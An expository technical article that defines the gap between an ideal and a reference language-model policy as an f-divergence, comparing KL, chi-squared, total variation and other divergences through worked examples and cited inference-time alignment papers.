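# Measuring inference-time misalignment as an f-divergence between an ideal policy and a reference policy

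## Language models as distributions, and how an f-divergence compares two of them

"Inference-time misalignment" describes the distance between how a language model responds when people use it and how it ought to respond, but the phrase has no standard definition. Theorists who need the quantity in a proof tend to call it a "discrepancy" between two models, or to ask how well one model "covers" another. They usually measure it with an f-divergence, a formula from statistics and information theory that expresses how far apart two probability distributions are as a single number.

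### Policies, rewards and inference-time alignment

A language model generates a response one token (a short piece of text) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities it computes from the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response. For a prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over all possible responses y. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and many papers use "policy" and "language model" interchangeably.

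*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak et al., 2023) treats an aligned language model as a target distribution, in which the probability of a text depends on how well it satisfies human preferences. We call this target the ideal policy, π*, and the fixed model that supplies the responses the reference policy, π_ref.

The ideal policy π* depends on the true reward, r*(x, y), which measures how good response y is as an answer to x. Sometimes a program can check this, as with a sum or code that comes with tests. Usually no such check exists, and developers train a second model to estimate the true reward, mostly from people's choices between pairs of responses. That model's output is the proxy reward, r̂(x, y). Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, assume a true reward for their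 analysis, but they also question in what sense such a number exists when people only compare responses in pairs. This doubt is fair, and any vagueness in r* carries over to π*.

Go and colleagues describe two broad ways to get closer to a target distribution. Developers can train a new model to imitate the target, or they can keep the existing model and change how they draw responses from it. The second approach is called inference-time alignment, because inference is the stage at which a trained model answers prompts. The model's weights stay frozen, and a procedure selects among its responses or reweights them. Rejection sampling, for instance, draws responses and discards those that fail a test.

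Sriraman and Block reduce the setting to what they call sample-and-evaluate access, in which an algorithm can draw independent responses from π_ref and look up r̂ for each one. Its efficiency is measured by the number of draws, N. The simplest such method, Best-of-N, is widely used. It draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one with the highest r̂. It needs no further training of the model, but it treats the proxy reward as if it were the true one, so when N is large it tends to return responses whose r̂ is higher than their true reward.

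A method that selects among draws from the reference policy π_ref works only if some of those draws are worth selecting. Suppose the ideal policy gives a particular excellent answer seven times in ten. If π_ref gives that answer once in ten tries, twenty draws will probably include it. If π_ref gives it once in a million tries, no practical number of draws is likely to include it. We need a number that measures this difference between the policies.

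### The density ratio and the definition

Take one prompt and drop x from the notation. For every response y, the density ratio is

w(y) = π*(y) / π_ref(y).

A ratio of 7 means the ideal policy gives the response seven times as often as the reference policy, and a ratio of 0.2 means a fifth as often. The ratios average 1 under π_ref, because multiplying each w(y) by π_ref(y) gives π*(y), and the probabilities π*(y) sum to 1.

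An f-divergence applies a function f to every ratio and averages the results under the reference policy:

D_f(π*‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · f(w(y)).

The function f is called the generator, and each choice of f gives a different divergence. According to Sason (2019), in *On Data-Processing and Majorization Inequalities for f-Divergences with Applications*, Ali and Silvey, Csiszár, and Morimoto independently introduced the family in the 1960s. The family brought together measures that statisticians and information theorists had previously treated separately.

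A made-up case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | π_ref | π* | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Correct but muddled | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With f(t) = (t − 1)², the generator of the chi-squared divergence, the sum is 0.1 × 36 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 4.02. The clear answer contributes 3.6 of this, because the reference policy gives it much less often than the ideal policy does.

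Two conditions on f make the result behave like a distance. The condition f(1) = 0 means that a response which the reference policy already gives at the right rate adds nothing. The other condition is convexity: the graph of f never bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so

D_f(π*‖π_ref) ≥ f(average of w) = f(1) = 0.

The divergence can therefore never be negative. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) adds that if f is also strictly convex at 1, meaning that its graph is not a straight line around that point, the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The extra condition is needed because a straight line such as f(t) = t − 1 is convex and satisfies f(1) = 0, yet its average is zero for every pair of distributions, since w always averages 1.

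The same cancellation means that a divergence has many generators. Adding c(t − 1) to f, for any constant c, adds c × (1 − 1) = 0 to the average. So (t − 1)² and t² − 1, which differ by 2(t − 1), both generate the chi-squared divergence, even though they take different values on individual responses. This is also why definitions vary between papers. Sriraman and Block require f to have zero slope at 1. For smooth generators, this requirement excludes no divergences, because subtracting the right multiple of t − 1 makes the slope zero without changing the divergence.

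### Responses that one policy never gives

The formula needs care where a probability is zero. Go and colleagues write out the full version, which in the present notation is

D_f(π*‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · f(w(y)) + f(0) · π_ref(A) + f′(∞) · π*(B).

The sum now runs only over responses that both policies can give. A is the set of responses that the ideal policy never gives, and B is the set that the reference policy never gives. The coefficient f(0) is the limit of f(t) as t decreases to zero, and it multiplies the probability that the reference policy puts on A. The coefficient f′(∞) is the limit of f(u)/u as u grows without bound, and it multiplies the probability that the ideal policy puts on B. Either coefficient can be infinite, but its term is still zero if the probability it multiplies is zero.

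For ordinary language models B is usually empty, because the network's standard final layer gives every text a probability above zero. Decoding settings that discard unlikely words before each draw can reduce some of these probabilities to zero. A is not empty for one target that Go and colleagues discuss, which removes every text containing a curse word from a pretrained model's distribution and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If, for example, the pretrained model curses in 20% of its responses, every clean response has w = 1/0.8 = 1.25 and every other response has w = 0. The total variation between the two policies is then 0.2. KL(π*‖π_ref) is log 1.25, about 0.22, but KL(π_ref‖π*) is infinite, because its generator −log t has f(0) = ∞ and the banned responses have probability 0.2 under π_ref.

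### Seven generators

The table lists the generators most relevant here, with their two penalties and the value of each divergence in the three-response example. Logarithms are natural.

| Divergence | Generator f(t) | f(0) | f′(∞) | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(π*‖π_ref) | t log t | 0 | ∞ | 1.06 |
| Reverse KL, KL(π_ref‖π*) | −log t | ∞ | 0 | 0.89 |
| Total variation, TV(π*, π_ref) | ½\|t − 1\| | ½ | ½ | 0.60 |
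| Chi-squared, χ²(π*‖π_ref) | (t − 1)² | 1 | ∞ | 4.02 |
| Squared Hellinger, H²(π*, π_ref) | (√t − 1)² | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Jensen-Shannon, JS(π*, π_ref) | t log t − (1 + t) log((1 + t)/2) | log 2 | log 2 | 0.43 |
| E_M(π*‖π_ref), for M ≥ 1 | max(t − M, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.30 (M = 4) |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is also called relative entropy. The price columns hint at what each generator penalises. Forward KL tolerates a reference policy that gives unwanted responses but penalises it without limit for missing wanted ones, and reverse KL does the opposite. The sum of a generator's entries in the two columns is the largest value its divergence can take, reached when the policies share no responses. This maximum is 1 for total variation, while both KL divergences and chi-squared have no maximum.

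Values in different rows of the table are not comparable. For example, the same pair of policies has a chi-squared divergence of 4.02 and a total variation of 0.60. Papers also scale some divergences differently, so a bound copied from one paper to another can be off by a factor of two. Sason and Verdú generate total variation from |t − 1| without the factor of 1/2, so their value is twice the one in the table, while their squared Hellinger distance is half the table's value. Many authors also halve the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

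E_M ignores every response whose ratio is at or below the threshold M and averages only the excess above it. Sason and Verdú, who write γ for the threshold, mention the nickname "hockey-stick divergence", after the shape of the graph. At M = 1, E_M equals total variation. For M above 1, the generator is flat around t = 1, so E_M can be zero for two quite different policies, as it is in the example once M reaches 7. E_M is therefore a poor test of whether two policies agree, but it is a good way to check whether the ideal policy ever makes a response more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. Sriraman and Block allow any M ≥ 0, but below 1 the generator no longer satisfies f(1) = 0, and E_M between two identical policies would be 1 − M.

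### Asymmetry, and what happens when responses are merged

Swapping the two policies generally changes the divergence. D_f(π_ref‖π*) equals D_g(π*‖π_ref), where g(t) = t · f(1/t). If f(t) = t log t, then g(t) = −log t, so the table can list both KL divergences with the arguments of D_f in the same order. The swap does not change total variation, squared Hellinger or Jensen-Shannon, but it does change chi-squared. In the example, the Pearson chi-squared χ²(π*‖π_ref) is 4.02 and the Neyman chi-squared χ²(π_ref‖π*) is about 2.31.

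The asymmetry fades as the policies approach each other. For any generator with a continuous second derivative at 1, the ratio of D_f to chi-squared tends to f″(1)/2 as the density ratios all approach 1. *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) gives this limit. Both KL divergences then approach half of chi-squared, and squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon approach a quarter. So the choice among these smooth generators hardly matters for a nearly ideal model. It matters a good deal in the example, where half of 4.02 is far from either KL value.

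For every f-divergence, grouping the responses into categories and comparing only the category probabilities never increases the divergence between the two policies. This is the data-processing inequality, which Sason and Verdú (2016) state in this form for an arbitrary partition of the outcomes. The proof applies Jensen's inequality again, this time within each category. The density ratio of a category is the average, under π_ref, of the ratios of the responses in it. Since f is convex, f of that average is at most the average of f over those ratios. Weighting each category by its probability under π_ref and summing gives the result.

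The size of the loss depends on which responses are merged. Suppose a grader marks the three responses only as correct or incorrect, so that the clear and muddled answers form one category with probability 0.5 under π_ref and 0.9 under π*. Forward KL drops from 1.06 to 0.37 and total variation from 0.60 to 0.40, because most of the gap lay in the clarity of the correct answers, which the grader no longer records. If the grader instead groups the muddled answer with the wrong one as unsatisfactory, forward KL falls only to 1.03. Total variation stays at 0.60 because both merged responses had ratios below 1, so no excess cancels a shortfall.

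Sason proves a stronger version for any random mapping from responses to labels, which covers raters who make mistakes, as long as their labels depend only on the response and not on which policy produced it. The divergence between two policies' true label frequencies is therefore a lower bound on the divergence between the policies themselves. A large value is evidence of a large gap between the policies, but a value near zero may only mean that the labels are coarse.

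### Forward and reverse

The names of the two KL divergences are easy to confuse. Go and colleagues call KL(p‖π_θ) the forward KL and KL(π_θ‖p) the reverse KL, where p is the aligned target distribution and π_θ is the trained model. By that convention KL(π*‖π_ref) is a forward KL, because the target, the ideal policy π*, comes first.

Papers on training penalties use "forward" and "reverse" differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to increase its reward minus a penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), for drifting from the starting model. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this penalty the reverse KL. That usage is consistent, because the model being trained comes first and the model it must stay close to comes second. But if the trained model is taken as the ideal policy, the same quantity is KL(π*‖π_ref), which the other convention calls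 forward.

Go and colleagues also show that this kind of training minimises a reverse KL, but theirs is KL(π_θ‖p), where p is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward. The statement that reinforcement learning from human feedback "uses the reverse KL" is therefore true in both papers but refers to two different quantities. The names also differ between tables of generators. Wang and colleagues list t log t as reverse KL, while Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, list it as KL and use "Reverse KL" for −log t.

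Writing out both arguments of a KL divergence makes its direction clear. Below, forward KL means KL(π*‖π_ref), the average of the log-ratio log w over the ideal policy's responses, and reverse KL means KL(π_ref‖π*), the average of −log w over the reference policy's responses. We use neither term for the training penalty KL(π‖π_ref).

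## The ideal policy and the definition of the gap

For one prompt x, the gap between the ideal policy and the reference policy is

Gap_f(x) = D_f(π*(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)),

where the dot stands for all possible responses. A model in use answers many prompts, so a definition for the whole model also needs μ, the distribution of the prompts that people send. The gap over μ is the average of the gaps on single prompts:

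Gap_f(μ) = Σ_x μ(x) · D_f(π*(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)).

This average is itself an f-divergence between two distributions over prompt-response pairs. The prompt x comes from μ in both, while the response y comes from π* in one and π_ref in the other. The density ratio of a pair is μ(x)π*(y|x) divided by μ(x)π_ref(y|x). The factor μ(x) cancels, leaving the density ratio of the response given its prompt, so averaging f over the pairs gives the sum above. The general properties of f-divergences, including the data-processing inequality, therefore hold for the average too. For this reason, Sriraman and Block work with one fixed prompt and leave the averaging to the end.

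The policies have to be compared separately on each prompt. Suppose users ask two yes-or-no questions equally often, the correct answers are "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, and the model always gives the opposite answer. Over both questions, the model and the ideal policy each answer "yes" half the time, so the divergence between their pooled answers is zero, even though the total variation on each question is 1, the largest possible value.

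Averaging can also hide rare failures. A prompt sent by one user in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to the average total variation, even if every response to it is wrong. But with forward KL, a single prompt with an infinite gap makes the average infinite, however rare the prompt is. Developers can also choose the prompt weights themselves. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a paper on restoring safety in reasoning models, averages a KL divergence over a mixture with weight λ on harmful prompts and 1 − λ on benign ones.

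### Names for the gap in the literature

Sriraman and Block write of the "discrepancy" between π* and π_ref. Their π* is a comparator policy, meaning any high-reward policy that serves as a benchmark for the sampling algorithm. They measure the discrepancy with E_M, and they object that earlier work chose chi-squared only because it pairs neatly with a squared-error measure of the reward model's mistakes. A related quantity in their paper is coverage, the probability that a response from π* has a density ratio of at least M:

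Cov_M(π*‖π_ref) = probability under π* that w(y) ≥ M.

In the three-response example, Cov_4 is 0.7, against 0.3 for E_4.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses "coverage" for the average of w under π*. This equals the average of w² under π_ref, which is 1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref), or 5.02 in the example. The name is misleading for both quantities, because a large value means that the reference policy covers the good responses badly.

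The same two papers also use "regret", a difference in quality, which Huang and colleagues define as the average true reward of π* minus that of the algorithm's response. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the gap limits the regret of a single draw from π_ref to R_max × TV(π*, π_ref), because moving a share of probability from one response to another can change the average reward by at most R_max times that share. Regret does not limit the gap, since two policies that always give different but equally good answers have a total variation of 1 and no regret.

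The nearest published definition comes from Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*. They study attributes such as the perceived gender of the people in generated pictures of doctors. A user specifies how often each attribute should occur, and an algorithm selects among the model's outputs. The "statistical alignment discrepancy" is an f-divergence between the distribution of attributes in the selected outputs and the user's target. Their target is the second argument, so what they call forward KL is reverse KL in the convention used here, with the target in the role of π*.

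Other papers use "misalignment" more loosely. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) uses a "misalignment score" to measure how badly a model's samples violate human preferences, and separately reports KL divergence from GPT-3 as a measure of general capability. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) uses the word for a mismatch between the distributions of a model's answers and human answers, and aims to minimise a distance between them. This is close to the gap defined above, except that Jo does not specify the distance and allows ones that are not f-divergences.

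### Choosing the ideal policy

The definition leaves π* open, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how it is filled in. Four choices are common.

| Ideal policy π* | What it assumes | KL(π*‖π_ref) is infinite if | KL(π_ref‖π*) is infinite if |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probability on the highest-reward response | One response is best and variety has no value | π_ref never gives that response | π_ref ever gives another response |
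| π_ref conditioned on an acceptable set G | Responses are acceptable or not, and π_ref has the right proportions among the acceptable ones | Never, provided π_ref sometimes gives a response in G | π_ref ever gives a response outside G |
| Tilted policy | The size of r* is meaningful, and somebody has chosen β | Never, for bounded rewards | Never, for bounded rewards |
| Human or expert demonstrator | The demonstrator's answers are the standard | The demonstrator gives a response that π_ref cannot give | π_ref gives a response that the demonstrator never gives |

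Total variation, squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon stay finite in every case.

Huang and colleagues use the first choice when they introduce inference-time alignment. They require the algorithm to find a response whose true reward is close to the maximum over all responses. This suits a question with one short correct answer, but it makes the gap very large for long answers. For example, if π_ref gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, and forward KL is about 21. The model may still answer the question well almost every time, in which case most of the gap reflects wording.

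Someone who asks ten times for the opening line of a story probably wants ten different lines, but a policy with a single response gives the same line every time. A defender of the first choice can answer that the reward should score all ten lines together, so that variety counts towards quality. This is sound in principle, but the policy would then produce a set of lines instead of one line, and the rewards that developers train usually score one response at a time.

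### Conditioning on acceptable responses

Let G be the set of acceptable responses to a prompt, and let p = π_ref(G) be the probability that the reference policy gives one of them. Conditioning removes everything outside G and rescales the rest. An acceptable response then has π*(y) = π_ref(y)/p, so its density ratio is 1/p, and every other response has a ratio of 0. Only two values of w occur, and the f-divergence has two terms:

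D_f(π*‖π_ref) = p · f(1/p) + (1 − p) · f(0).

Substituting the generators gives:

- Forward KL: p · (1/p) · log(1/p) + 0 = log(1/p).
- Chi-squared: p(1/p − 1)² + (1 − p) = (1 − p)²/p + (1 − p) = 1/p − 1.
- Total variation: ½[p(1/p − 1) + (1 − p)] = 1 − p.
- Reverse KL: infinite whenever p < 1, as for the curse-word filter described earlier, which is the case p = 0.8.

| p = π_ref(G) | Forward KL | Chi-squared | Total variation | Reverse KL |
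|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 | ∞ |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 9 | 0.9 | ∞ |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 999 | 0.999 | ∞ |

When p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, acceptable responses become a hundred times rarer. Total variation barely changes because it is already near its maximum, while forward KL triples and chi-squared grows by a factor of 111. Reverse KL is infinite at both values and at p = 0.999, so it is the same for a model that fails once in a thousand tries and one that almost always fails.

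Why should the ideal policy keep the reference policy's proportions inside G? Lee and colleagues give a reason. For any policy q that gives only acceptable responses,

KL(q‖π_ref) = log(1/p) + KL(q‖π_ref conditioned on G).

The proof uses the fact that, inside G, π_ref(y) equals p times its conditioned version. So log(q/π_ref) is log(1/p) plus the log-ratio of q to the conditioned policy, and averaging under q gives the result. The second term is zero only when q is the conditioned policy, so the conditioned policy is the acceptable policy closest to π_ref in this KL. In the three-response example, suppose G contains the two correct answers, so that p = 0.5. A policy that always gives the clear answer has a forward KL of log 10 = 2.30. Of this, 0.69 comes from giving only acceptable answers, and the other 1.61 comes from favouring the clear answer over the muddled one.

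Whether that 1.61 is undesirable depends on what the developers want. Lee and colleagues want to preserve the model's reasoning, so they count it as unnecessary change. If the developers want clarity, the conditioned policy is the wrong ideal, since it gives the muddled answer 80% of the time.

A benchmark that scores responses as harmful or harmless roughly estimates this gap. Lee and colleagues report that Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, responded harmfully to 68% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. If we take that rate as the average probability of a harmful response, the average total variation between the model and its harmless version is 0.68, because the total variation on each prompt is 1 − p, where p is the probability of a harmless response. The average forward KL is at least log(1/0.32), about 1.14. It can be much larger, since a few prompts with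 tiny values of p greatly raise the average of log(1/p) but barely change the average of p.

The weak point of this choice is the set G. A filter that checks only for harm also accepts a refusal to answer a harmless question. Lee and colleagues tested an earlier method that trains a model to refuse directly. On the same Qwen3 model, it cut harmful responses on one benchmark from 66% to 12%, but the model then refused 84% of the harmless prompts in a test of excessive caution. If the filter checks only for harm, those refusals add nothing to the gap.

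The target used by Jiang and colleagues extends the same idea from one acceptable set to several categories. Each category gets a target frequency, and the model's own distribution within each category is unchanged. Suppose a model draws 90% of its doctors as men and 10% as women, and a user wants equal numbers. Every picture of a woman then has a density ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and every picture of a man a ratio of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, which gives a forward KL of 0.51. Since all pictures within a category have the same ratio, the gap between the policies equals the gap between the category frequencies.

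### The tilted policy

An acceptable set treats all its members alike. The tilted policy uses the size of the reward as well:

π*_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r*(x, y)/β) / Z_β(x), where Z_β(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r*(x, y)/β).

The exponential raises the probability of high-reward responses relative to low-reward ones, and the normalising sum Z_β makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives this policy as the unique solution of the objective that rewards quality and penalises KL(π‖π_ref) with weight β. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) derive the same formula from Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and a likelihood proportional to exp(r/β) that a person prefers the response. They call the result the "optimal aligned distribution". In their experiments, however, r is a learned proxy r̂, so the distribution is ideal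 only to the extent that r̂ agrees with r*.

The gap depends strongly on β, even when the model and the rewards stay the same. In the three-response example, suppose the true rewards are 1 for the clear answer, 0.5 for the muddled one and 0 for the wrong one. With β = 1, the tilted policy gives the clear answer 19% of the time, and forward KL is 0.06. With β = 0.25, the figures are 61% and 0.92. With β = 0.05, the tilted policy gives the clear answer more than 99.9% of the time, and forward KL is 2.30, the same to two decimals as for the policy that always gives the clear answer. A gap measured against a tilted policy therefore means little unless β is reported, and a developer can make the gap as small as desired by raising β.

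The tilted policy always gives a finite gap when rewards are bounded. If r* lies between 0 and R_max, then exp(r*/β) and Z_β both lie between 1 and exp(R_max/β). Every density ratio therefore lies between exp(-R_max/β) and exp(R_max/β), so both KL divergences are finite. The first two ideal policies are limits of the tilted policy as β falls towards zero. In general, it concentrates on the highest-reward response. If the reward is 1 inside G and 0 outside, it converges to the reference policy conditioned on G.

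### Human and expert demonstrators

The fourth choice of ideal policy is the distribution of answers that a group of people gives, which requires no reward. Jo takes this distribution from opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center and from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess how 100 people answered a question. When Pew asked what priority the federal government should give to education spending, 53.8% of respondents chose "a top priority" and 3.9% said it should not be done. A question like this has no highest-reward answer, and a model that simulates the public should reproduce the full distribution.

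For survey questions with ordered options, Jo measures the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move along the scale. An f-divergence doesn't reflect this because it depends only on density ratios, so it penalizes mistaking "a top priority" for "an important, but not a top priority" as much as mistaking it for "should not be done". *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) makes the same distinction when comparing opinions, using the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and the Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of a halved Jensen-Shannon divergence) for unordered ones.

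For the *Family Feud* questions, Jo used total variation and sampled 100 answers per question from Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model. On about 30% of the questions, none of the sampled answers matched one that people had given, so the estimated total variation was 1. After training on human answers, this share fell to 20% on new questions, where the average total variation was 0.67. The model may still be able to give a human answer when the estimate is 1, because 100 samples can easily miss low-probability responses. Forward KL estimated from the same samples would be infinite on these questions, although the model's real probabilities might give a finite value.

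Using people as the standard also means copying their mistakes. If experts get 5% of a set of questions wrong, a model that gets all of them right has a positive gap. As the model's probability of making the experts' mistakes approaches zero, its forward KL grows without bound. The gap is a reasonable measure when the purpose is to simulate people, but a poor measure of quality for a model that might outperform its demonstrators.

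### Why the ideal policy is out of reach

All four policies are easy to write down, but none can be sampled from directly. Four separate obstacles prevent this, and each has different remedies.

The true reward r* is usually unknown, and Huang and colleagues point out that no algorithm can achieve high true reward with a very inaccurate reward model. Replacing r* with r̂ in the tilted policy's formula changes the target, and more computation only brings the responses closer to that new target. Using the demonstrator's distribution as the ideal policy avoids the need for a reward, but that distribution is known only through a limited number of recorded answers.

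The normalising sum Z_β runs over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^1000 responses of 200 tokens. Faria and Smith state that both computing Z_β and sampling exactly from the tilted policy are intractable. But the ratio of two responses' probabilities does not contain Z_β, and their method, QAlign, uses this ratio. It starts with one response from the model, picks a random position in it and has the model rewrite everything from there on. It accepts the new version with probability min(1, exp(Δ/β) × old length / new length), where Δ is the change in reward, and otherwise keeps the old version. After enough repetitions, the responses follow the tilted policy for the learned reward, so sampling approximately from that policy does not require Z_β.

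Rejection sampling gives responses from the reference policy conditioned on G, but any real procedure stops after finitely many draws, and with p = 0.001 a hundred draws contain no acceptable response about 90% of the time. Jiang and colleagues prove that no procedure with a fixed limit on its number of draws can match a target exactly for all possible model frequencies. Lee and colleagues make acceptable responses more common by adding an instruction that tells the model to refuse harmful requests. This can shift the target, because the instruction may favour some acceptable responses over others. They bound the extra KL by the average of log(1 + V), where V measures how unevenly the instruction raises the probabilities of acceptable responses. If the instruction multiplies all of them by the same factor, V is zero and the target does not change.

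The last obstacle is a reference policy that never or almost never gives the good responses. This violates what *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes as the central premise of inference-time alignment. Jiang and colleagues show that exact matching is impossible when the target includes attributes that the model never produces, and Faria and Smith warn that reweighting independent draws gives poor results even when high-reward responses are infrequent. The remedy is to change π_ref, by further training or by a different prompt. Prompts do not always work, since Jiang and colleagues found that image models sometimes ignored a direct request for a particular attribute.

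## What each divergence penalises

A reference policy π_ref can differ from the ideal policy π* by giving good responses too rarely, bad responses too often, or both. The density ratio w is far above 1 for a good response that π_ref gives too rarely and near 0 for a bad response that it gives too often. Different f-divergences penalise these two faults by different amounts, so two divergences can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

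### A bland model and a harmful model

Suppose each response to a prompt is adequate, excellent or harmful, and treat each type as a single response. The ideal policy gives an excellent response about 20% of the time and a harmful one 0.1% of the time. A bland model is as safe as the ideal policy but gives an excellent response only 1% of the time. A harmful model gives an excellent response as often as the ideal policy but a harmful one 19% of the time.

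| Response | π* | π_ref, bland model | w | π_ref, harmful model | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 0.800 | 0.989 | 0.81 | 0.611 | 1.31 |
| Excellent | 0.199 | 0.010 | 19.9 | 0.199 | 1 |
| Harmful | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.190 | 0.0053 |

Each model has 0.189 of its probability in the wrong place. The bland model gives adequate responses where it should give excellent ones, and the harmful model gives harmful responses where it should give adequate ones. Total variation is therefore 0.189 for both, although anyone running a medical advice service would much prefer the bland model.

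### The two prices in a generator

The coefficients f(0) and f′(∞), introduced earlier for responses that only one of the policies gives, are also limits of the penalty for responses that both give. Each response contributes π_ref(y) · f(w(y)), which equals π*(y) · f(w(y))/w(y). The penalty per unit of π_ref probability therefore tends to f(0) as w(y) → 0, and the penalty per unit of π* probability tends to f′(∞) as w(y) → ∞.

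If the ideal policy gives a response with probability a and the reference policy's probability of giving it falls to zero, the response's contribution to the divergence approaches a · f′(∞). If the reference policy gives a response with probability b and the ideal policy's probability of giving it falls to zero, the contribution approaches b · f(0). So f′(∞) is the largest penalty per unit of probability for omitting a response the ideal policy gives, and f(0) is the largest for giving one the ideal policy never gives.

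These penalties depend on which of a divergence's equivalent generators is used, because adding c(t − 1) to f raises f′(∞) by c and lowers f(0) by c. For a fair comparison, all generators should have zero slope at 1. *On f-Divergences* (Sason, 2018) also uses this convention. A convex f with f(1) = 0 and zero slope at 1 is never negative, so no response can contribute negatively to the divergence.

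| Divergence | Generator with zero slope at 1 | Price of bad responses, f(0) | Price of neglecting good ones, f′(∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | t log t − t + 1 | 1 | ∞ |
| Reverse KL | t − 1 − log t | ∞ | 1 |

Only the two KL rows differ from the earlier table of generators. Chi-squared gives the same penalties as forward KL. Total variation, squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon each give both faults the same finite penalty, and E_M with M above 1 penalises only neglect.

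Forward KL penalises bad responses even though its usual generator, t log t, has f(0) = 0. A model that puts probability on bad responses has less left for the others, so their ratios rise above 1, and with t log t the penalty appears there. With the zero-slope version of the generator, the penalty appears on the bad responses themselves and is at most 1.

Total variation is usually generated by ½|t − 1|, which has a kink at 1 and so no single slope there. The function max(t − 1, 0) generates the same divergence but divides the penalty differently between the two faults, so that division is a matter of convention. The two penalty rates sum to 1 whichever function is used.

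The E_M-divergence makes the separation between the faults exact. As Sason writes it, E_M(π*‖π_ref) is the largest value of π*(S) − M · π_ref(S) over all sets S of responses. It therefore measures how much probability the ideal policy puts on responses that the reference policy neglects by more than a factor of M. With the arguments swapped, E_M(π_ref‖π*) measures overproduction in the same way. Sason and Verdú show that KL and chi-squared are weighted totals of these two quantities over all thresholds M ≥ 1:

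KL(π*‖π_ref) = ∫₁^∞ [E_M(π*‖π_ref)/M + E_M(π_ref‖π*)/M²] dM

χ²(π*‖π_ref) = ∫₁^∞ [2 · E_M(π*‖π_ref) + 2 · E_M(π_ref‖π*)/M³] dM

Reverse KL has the same form as forward KL with the weights 1/M and 1/M² exchanged. Each divergence's two penalties are the areas under its two weights from M = 1 to infinity. For forward KL, the area under 1/M is infinite and the area under 1/M² is 1. For chi-squared, the weights are 2 and 2/M³, and the areas are again infinite and 1.

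### How the ranking flips

Forward KL is the average of log w under the ideal policy:

- Bland model: 0.8 log 0.809 + 0.199 log 19.9 + 0.001 log 1 = −0.1697 + 0.5952 + 0 = 0.425.
- Harmful model: 0.8 log 1.309 + 0.199 log 1 + 0.001 log 0.00526 = 0.2156 + 0 − 0.0052 = 0.210.

Reverse KL is the average of −log w under the reference policy:

- Bland model: 0.989 × 0.2121 − 0.010 × 2.991 + 0 = 0.2097 − 0.0299 = 0.180.
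- Harmful model: −0.611 × 0.2695 + 0 + 0.190 × 5.247 = −0.1647 + 0.9969 = 0.832.

For chi-squared, each term π_ref(w − 1)² equals (π* − π_ref)²/π_ref, and every nonzero difference in this example is 0.189, whose square is 0.0357:

- Bland model: 0.0357/0.989 + 0.0357/0.010 = 0.04 + 3.57 = 3.61.
- Harmful model: 0.0357/0.611 + 0.0357/0.190 = 0.06 + 0.19 = 0.25.

The bland model is twice as far from the ideal policy as the harmful one under forward KL, and almost fifteen times as far under chi-squared. Under reverse KL, the harmful model is more than four times as far from the ideal policy as the bland one.

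| Divergence | Bland model | Harmful model |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Forward KL, KL(π*‖π_ref) | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Chi-squared, χ²(π*‖π_ref) | 3.61 | 0.25 |
| E_4(π*‖π_ref) | 0.159 | 0 |
| Reverse KL, KL(π_ref‖π*) | 0.180 | 0.832 |
| Chi-squared, χ²(π_ref‖π*) | 0.22 | 35.8 |
| E_4(π_ref‖π*) | 0 | 0.186 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.130 | 0.176 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.115 | 0.139 |

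Squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon penalise the two faults equally, yet both are larger for the harmful model because it gives harmful responses 190 times too often, while the bland model gives excellent ones about 20 times too rarely. If the bland model gave excellent responses 190 times too rarely, its squared Hellinger distance would be 0.182, about the same as the harmful model's 0.176.

How fast a penalty grows matters as well as its limit. Suppose the bland model gives an excellent response once in ten thousand tries instead of once in a hundred, with adequate responses taking up the difference. Forward KL rises from 0.425 to 1.33 because it depends on the logarithm of the density ratio. Chi-squared depends on the ratio itself and rises from 3.61 to 396. Reverse KL rises only from 0.180 to 0.221, and it would be 0.222 if the model never gave an excellent response. This difference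 matters for inference-time methods because the density ratio of the good responses determines how many samples the methods need.

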